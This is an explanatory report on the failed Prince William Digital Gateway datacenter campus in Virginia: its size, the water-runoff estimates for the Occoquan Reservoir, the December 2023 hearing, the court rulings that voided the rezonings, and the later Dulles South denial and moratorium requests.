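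A pause of a year or less should cost Loudoun little revenue at first, because existing datacenters will keep replacing their servers and companies will keep filling buildings already under construction. The loss would come several years later, when fewer new datacenters would open because of the pause. A permanent limit would have a larger financial effect, because the county would give up future growth in its biggest source of revenue. But it would also leave more land for the smaller businesses the county wants to attract, and make the county less exposed if datacenter companies cut their spending.

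## The Prince William Digital Gateway

The Prince William Digital Gateway was a plan to build up to 37 datacenters on farmland and woods beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, the site of two Civil War battles. It would have been one of the largest datacenter campuses in the world. Prince William's supervisors approved it in December 2023, before anyone had finished a study of its effect on the Occoquan Reservoir, a major source of drinking water. State judges voided the approval because the county had advertised the public hearing incorrectly, and no court decided whether the campus would have harmed the environment. The last developer dropped the project in July 2026.

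### Who proposed it and how large it was

Landowners around Pageland Lane, near Gainesville, started the project in late 2020, when they approached county supervisors because they wanted to sell to datacenter developers, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026). In July 2021 the supervisors agreed to consider amending the county's comprehensive plan, the counterpart of Loudoun's general plan.

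Two datacenter companies, QTS and Compass Datacenters, later applied to rezone land in the corridor. Judge Stuart Raphael (2026), in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley*, gives the dimensions that the county approved:

| Rezoning | Developer | Land | Floor area | Height limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | Compass | 884 acres | 11.5 million sq ft | 85 feet on most of the site |
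| Digital Gateway North | QTS | 534 acres | 7.0 million sq ft | 83 feet |
| Digital Gateway South | QTS | 342 acres | 3.7 million sq ft | 60 feet |
| Total | | 1,760 acres | 22.2 million sq ft | |

That is almost twice the floor area of all 55 datacenters completed in Prince William by tax year 2025. Some accounts give larger figures because the plan amendment covered about 2,100 acres. A memo by Fairfax County EQAC (2022), an environmental advisory council in the neighboring county, put the possible floor area at up to 27.6 million square feet.

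At 150 watts per square foot, the average for Prince William's turnkey datacenters, the campus would have had about 3,300 MW of capacity. At 80 watts per square foot, JLARC's statewide ratio of load to floor area, it would have drawn about 1,800 MW, not far below the recent peak demand of all the county's existing datacenters.

### The case for building it

The owners had a property-rights argument as well as a financial one. For more than 20 years the county had reserved the area, part of a belt known as the Rural Crescent, mainly for farms and houses on lots of at least 10 acres. Those rules kept land prices low, so the owners were in effect paying for open country that other residents enjoyed for free. Even a fraction of the price of datacenter land in eastern Loudoun would be worth far more to an owner than the right to build one house on 10 acres.

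Some neighbors had also relied on the rural rules. Jeffrey Jensen, who keeps 25 beehives beside the site, testified that he and his wife moved there in 2008 to retire in a protected rural area. He feared that a datacenter next door would lower his property value. Virginia law generally doesn't guarantee either side the zoning it wants, so the elected supervisors had to choose.

Supporters also expected billions of dollars in private investment and possibly hundreds of millions in tax revenue. The tax estimate is plausible. At the $18 per square foot that Loudoun collected in 2020, the finished campus would bring in about $400 million a year, although Prince William sets its own tax rates and construction could have taken 10 to 15 years. QTS's promise of thousands of jobs is also plausible. The finished campus would employ roughly 4,400 people at JLARC's figure of about 50 workers per 250,000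 square feet, or fewer if very large buildings need fewer workers per square foot.

### How paving affects the reservoir

The corridor drains toward Bull Run and the Occoquan Reservoir, which supplies water to 1.2 million people, according to Green Risks' *The Occoquan Model Run* (2026). Potomac Local News' *Occoquan watershed study won’t delay data center decisions despite pollution concerns* (2022) reported that about two-thirds of Prince William's stormwater ends up in the reservoir.

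Paving sends more rain into streams during a storm and leaves less to soak into the groundwater that keeps them flowing in dry weather. Engineers often estimate the extra storm runoff with a simple formula:

share of storm rain that runs off = 0.05 + 0.009 × percentage of land under hard surfaces

Virginia Tech researchers who modeled the reservoir's watershed assumed that hard surfaces cover 3.5% of agricultural land in Prince William. By the formula, about 8% of storm rain runs off such land, and 50% would have run off the campus if buildings, roads and parking had covered half of it. The county gets about 44 inches of rain a year, roughly 90% of it in storms large enough to cause runoff. Runoff from the 1,760 acres would therefore have risen about sixfold, from 150 million gallons a year to 950 million. Ponds would have slowed this water, but most of it would still have reached the streams.

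Runoff carries the most soil during construction, when the ground is bare. Afterward, the stronger runoff erodes stream banks. The soil takes up space in the reservoir and brings phosphorus, which feeds algae. In May 2022 the National Parks Conservation Association released an estimate by engineer Kevin Draganchuk that the Gateway could send up to 57,000 tons of sediment into the Occoquan watershed, or about 27 tons per acre. The association already believed the project threatened the reservoir when it hired him. The figure is also a maximum, since barriers and settling ponds would trap some of the soil and some would settle in streams before it reached the reservoir.

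Salt is harder to control because it dissolves, and neither ponds nor ordinary water treatment removes it. Most of it comes from winter road maintenance. Datacenters need little parking because they have few workers, and their roofs aren't salted, so the campus would probably have added less salt than a shopping center with the same area of hard surface. Cooling towers could have added more salt by draining mineral-rich water to the sewers. A draft Fairfax County report lists salinity in the Occoquan as a concern and links it to datacenters, but the Virginia Tech model didn't cover salt.

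Farms and houses pollute the reservoir too. In June 2022 the supervisors saw slides, posted by Prince William County, that listed fertilizer, livestock waste and failing septic systems among the sources. A fair comparison would subtract the pollution the farms already caused, which would make the Gateway look somewhat less harmful.

The campus would also have covered only about half a percent of the reservoir's roughly 580-square-mile watershed. It could have badly damaged the small streams on and near the site while changing the reservoir only slightly. The larger risk to drinking water comes from many such projects together, so the water utility wanted a study of the whole watershed.

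### The water study that came after the votes

On March 21, 2022, Fairfax Water, the utility that draws on the reservoir, asked Prince William to seek a comprehensive study before changing its plans for the corridor. The utility pointed out that the region already had computer models and a laboratory that monitors the watershed, according to Bristow Beat's *Fairfax Water Addresses Development & Quality of Drinking Water from Occoquan*. InsideNoVa's *PW Digital Gateway water concerns acknowledged* (2022) reported that Supervisor Jeanine Lawson asked for a presentation from the utility and that the board scheduled a work session on water quality. Fairfax County's supervisors also urged Prince William to consider a study first.

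A resolution proposed in summer 2022 called for the Northern Virginia Regional Commission, a planning body for local governments, to report the results of a water study before the board considered the Gateway, according to Bristow Beat's *Prince William supervisors propose water study on effects of future land use*. The board ordered a study that August but didn't wait for the results before making its decisions. It adopted the plan amendment on November 1, 2022. The study wasn't funded until February 2024, two months after the rezoning, and the Virginia Tech team finished it in late 2025.

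The researchers estimated that urban land would grow from 29% of the watershed to 39% by 2040. In the most extreme scenarios, flow rose by up to 70% in some streams, phosphorus rose by more than 50%, and ammonia rose by more than 60%. These scenarios include heavier rainfall, so development wouldn't cause all of the increases. The Gateway would account for about 5% of the added urban land.

The results also can't answer Fairfax Water's original question. The researchers included the corridor in the area to be developed but didn't isolate its effect. They assumed that construction would continue at its past pace, which may be too slow given how much datacenter space the county has approved. Their model is old and leaves out groundwater, and it correctly predicted whether streamflow would rise or fall only about 70% of the time. Better evidence is possible because scientists have monitored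 the Occoquan for decades. *Quantifying Long-term Hydrologic Response in an Urbanizing Basin* uses up to 24 years of measured rainfall, streamflow and land cover from four Occoquan headwater basins.

The table shows how little of the analysis was ready when the board approved the rezoning.

| Subject | Who asked for or did the work | Status at the December 2023 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir water quality | Fairfax Water asked, Virginia Tech did the work | Ordered but not funded |
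| Sediment from the site | Draganchuk, for the National Parks Conservation Association | Published in May 2022 |
| Views from the battlefield | The developers | Done |
| Views and noise in the nearest neighborhoods | Nobody | Not done |
| Developers' promises on noise | County staff | Not reviewed, because staff lacked the expertise |

### Forest, battlefield views and power lines

In its comments on the proposal, the Virginia Department of Forestry (2022), which manages a state forest near the corridor, quoted a National Park Service superintendent's concerns about development elsewhere in the county, including stormwater and the spread of invasive species into protected forest. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many trees the Gateway would have removed. Nobody could precisely calculate the tree loss, paved area or runoff when the board voted, because the developers hadn't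 submitted the footprints of the buildings.

The tallest buildings could have been 85 feet high, about as tall as an eight-story apartment block. The developers studied how the campus would look from the battlefield, but not from Oak Valley and the other closest neighborhoods. Preservation groups also objected to building on the land because the fighting in 1862 spread beyond the park's present boundary, and construction could destroy anything still buried there. The American Battlefield Trust was among those who sued.

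The developers promised to keep noise at the edge of residential land within the limits of the county's 1989 ordinance. The county's noise consultant later judged those limits far too loose for a constant hum. The promise didn't cover construction or generators running during an outage. The night limit of 55 decibels would have allowed a sound more than three times as loud as the usual background in quiet parts of the county.

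Opponents also objected to the new substations and transmission lines. A campus drawing 1,800 MW would have needed them, and they would have affected land beyond the three rezonings. The lines' routes would have depended on later decisions by Dominion and state regulators, so the supervisors couldn't weigh most of the effect on that land when they voted.

### The 27-hour hearing

In September 2022 the county's planning commission recommended the plan amendment, on the understanding that the county would deal with noise and environmental problems. In November 2023 the commission recommended that the board deny all three rezonings, and county staff agreed.

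The hearing began on December 12, 2023. A lawyer for some of the neighbors had already warned the board that its newspaper advertisements were defective. Supervisor Robert Weir moved to postpone until the county had given proper notice, but the motion failed five to three. The board then heard more than 17 hours of public comment. During the night the developers submitted revised promises, which staff said they hadn't been able to check thoroughly.

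A motion to deny the rezonings failed on a four-four tie. The motion to approve them then passed four to three. Supervisor Kenny Boddye abstained, according to *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority to Pause High-Demand Projects* (Kiser, 2026). If he had voted no, the motion would have tied and failed. The board's chair, Ann Wheeler, whose term ended that month, voted yes. Raphael noted that it was unclear whether the board would have approved the project at a later hearing.

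### Why the courts voided the rezonings

Two groups of neighbors sued within 30 days, and both argued that the county had broken the rules for advertising the hearing. The county had planned to run advertisements in the *Washington Post* on November 28 and December 5. The newspaper asked the board's clerk to confirm the order, but she missed the deadline, so the November 28 advertisement didn't run. The county kept the hearing date and ran advertisements on December 2, 5 and 9 instead.

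| Rule | What happened |
|---|---|
| At least six days between the first and second advertisements (state and county) | The first two ran three days apart |
| Hearing at least five days after the second advertisement (county) | If the December 9 advertisement counts as the second, the hearing came only three days later |
| Proposed ordinances available to read when the advertisement appears (state and county) | The clerk received them on December 7, after the first two had run |

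The state had dropped the five-day rule in July 2023, but Prince William didn't remove it from its ordinance until 2024. Even if the email hadn't been missed and the original advertisements had run on time, both would have appeared before the public could read the ordinances.

Judge Tracy Hudson sided with the county in October 2024 and dismissed one lawsuit. Hudson blamed the newspaper for the missing advertisement, and state law excuses omissions that are the newspaper's fault. Judge Kimberly Irving heard evidence in the other lawsuit, brought by the Oak Valley Homeowners Association and 11 other landowners, and found the county at fault. She voided all three rezonings in August 2025. The Virginia Court of Appeals upheld her decision on March 31, 2026 and reversed Hudson's.

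The county and developers argued that neighbors who knew about the hearing, and in some cases spoke at it, could not challenge the notice. The appeals court rejected this because the advertising rules protect the whole public. It acknowledged that strict enforcement can undo months of planning over a single day's error, but said the legislature had chosen exact deadlines. Real estate and homebuilding groups had supported the county.

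Environmental harm mattered in the case only because neighbors had to show that the project threatened them personally. They described noise, traffic, lost views, lower property values and possible damage to their wells. The court found the risk of these harms serious enough to let the neighbors sue, but it didn't find that the campus would have caused the harms. Raphael wrote that it wasn't the court's place to take sides in the debate over datacenters.

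A separate challenge to the 2022 plan amendment failed. In *Oak Valley Homeowners Association, Inc. v. Prince William County Board of Supervisors* (Raphael, 2025), the same court rejected the claim that supervisors had a legal duty to "listen to and consider" the public's comments. The Virginia Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in December 2025.

The county had spent about $1.7 million defending the rezonings, according to *Prince William County Votes Against Massive Data Center Plan* (Williams, 2026). In April 2026 the board and Compass withdrew from the litigation. QTS continued alone until July 2, when it ended the project (*QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project*, Potomac Local News, 2026). The land is back under its agricultural zoning, but the plan amendment still describes it as a place for datacenters. Another developer could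 apply but would need a new board vote.

### The Dulles South vote

Five days after QTS withdrew, the supervisors considered an even bigger project, the Dulles South Innovation Center, which would have covered about 1,940 acres north of the Gateway, next to the Loudoun and Fairfax county lines. On July 7, 2026, the board unanimously denied the plan amendment the project needed, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026).

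The project could have included up to 43 million square feet, almost twice as much as the Gateway, on a slightly larger area. Potomac Local News' *Prince William Board Rejects Dulles South Data Center Proposal in Gainesville* (2026) reported that county staff opposed it because of its effects on traffic, infrastructure, the environment and the surrounding rural area. Staff estimated that daily vehicle trips would rise from 2,535 to 43,570, which is high for datacenters, probably because the plan also included mixed-use development. George Stewart, whose district includes the site, cited the streams that feed the Occoquan and the area's rural character.

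Supporters asked the board to let the county keep studying the proposal. Beth Waller, who has lived on Sanders Lane since 1997, said the area already had traffic backups and strained power infrastructure, and that the project could bring revenue and green space. Another landowner, Jennifer Newfield, cited a projection of $38 billion in revenue over 20 years. That is about $44 a year per square foot if every building opened in the first year, and more if some opened later. Loudoun collected less than half that rate in 2020. Newer and more expensive servers could explain some of the difference, but the projection looks optimistic. At Loudoun's 2020 rate, the total would be about $15 billion, still a very large sum for the county.

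Staff advised against both the Gateway rezonings and Dulles South, but the board approved the Gateway and later unanimously rejected Dulles South. By then, the board's membership had changed, and the county had just lost a long and expensive court case. Supervisor Victor Angry, who had made the motion to approve the Gateway, now wanted a pause so that residents could help shape a plan for the area.

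### Requests for a pause in Prince William

On September 22, 2026, the supervisors voted eight to zero to end most by-right approval of datacenters, with a grace period for applications until December 21. Residents then asked for a 12-month pause on new applications that need a board vote, according to Potomac Local News' *Gainesville residents seek 12-month data center pause* (2026). They wanted the county to first update its rules on noise, lighting and distance from homes. Loudoun's supervisors approved a similar pause in November, but Prince William's had not scheduled the request as of October 30.

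The organizers said they had counted more than 10 million square feet of datacenter and substation applications since early September. That is nearly half the size of the Gateway, although some of it may never be built. They also said that almost no projects in the county had relied on by-right approval alone. If so, individual board votes will still decide most projects, and the September vote will change less than it seems to.

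The board's chair, Deshundra Jefferson, prefers to reject unsuitable projects one at a time. This avoids the legal risk of a moratorium but sets no overall limit on paving in the Occoquan watershed or on new power lines. Boddye wants the state to give counties clear authority to defer decisions while they study effects on water, power and air. Kiser notes that Boddye has received substantial campaign contributions from datacenter developers and landowners, and works for a firm marketing a datacenter site in West Virginia. Boddye's proposal would still settle the legal doubt about moratoriums that Loudoun's county attorney raised.
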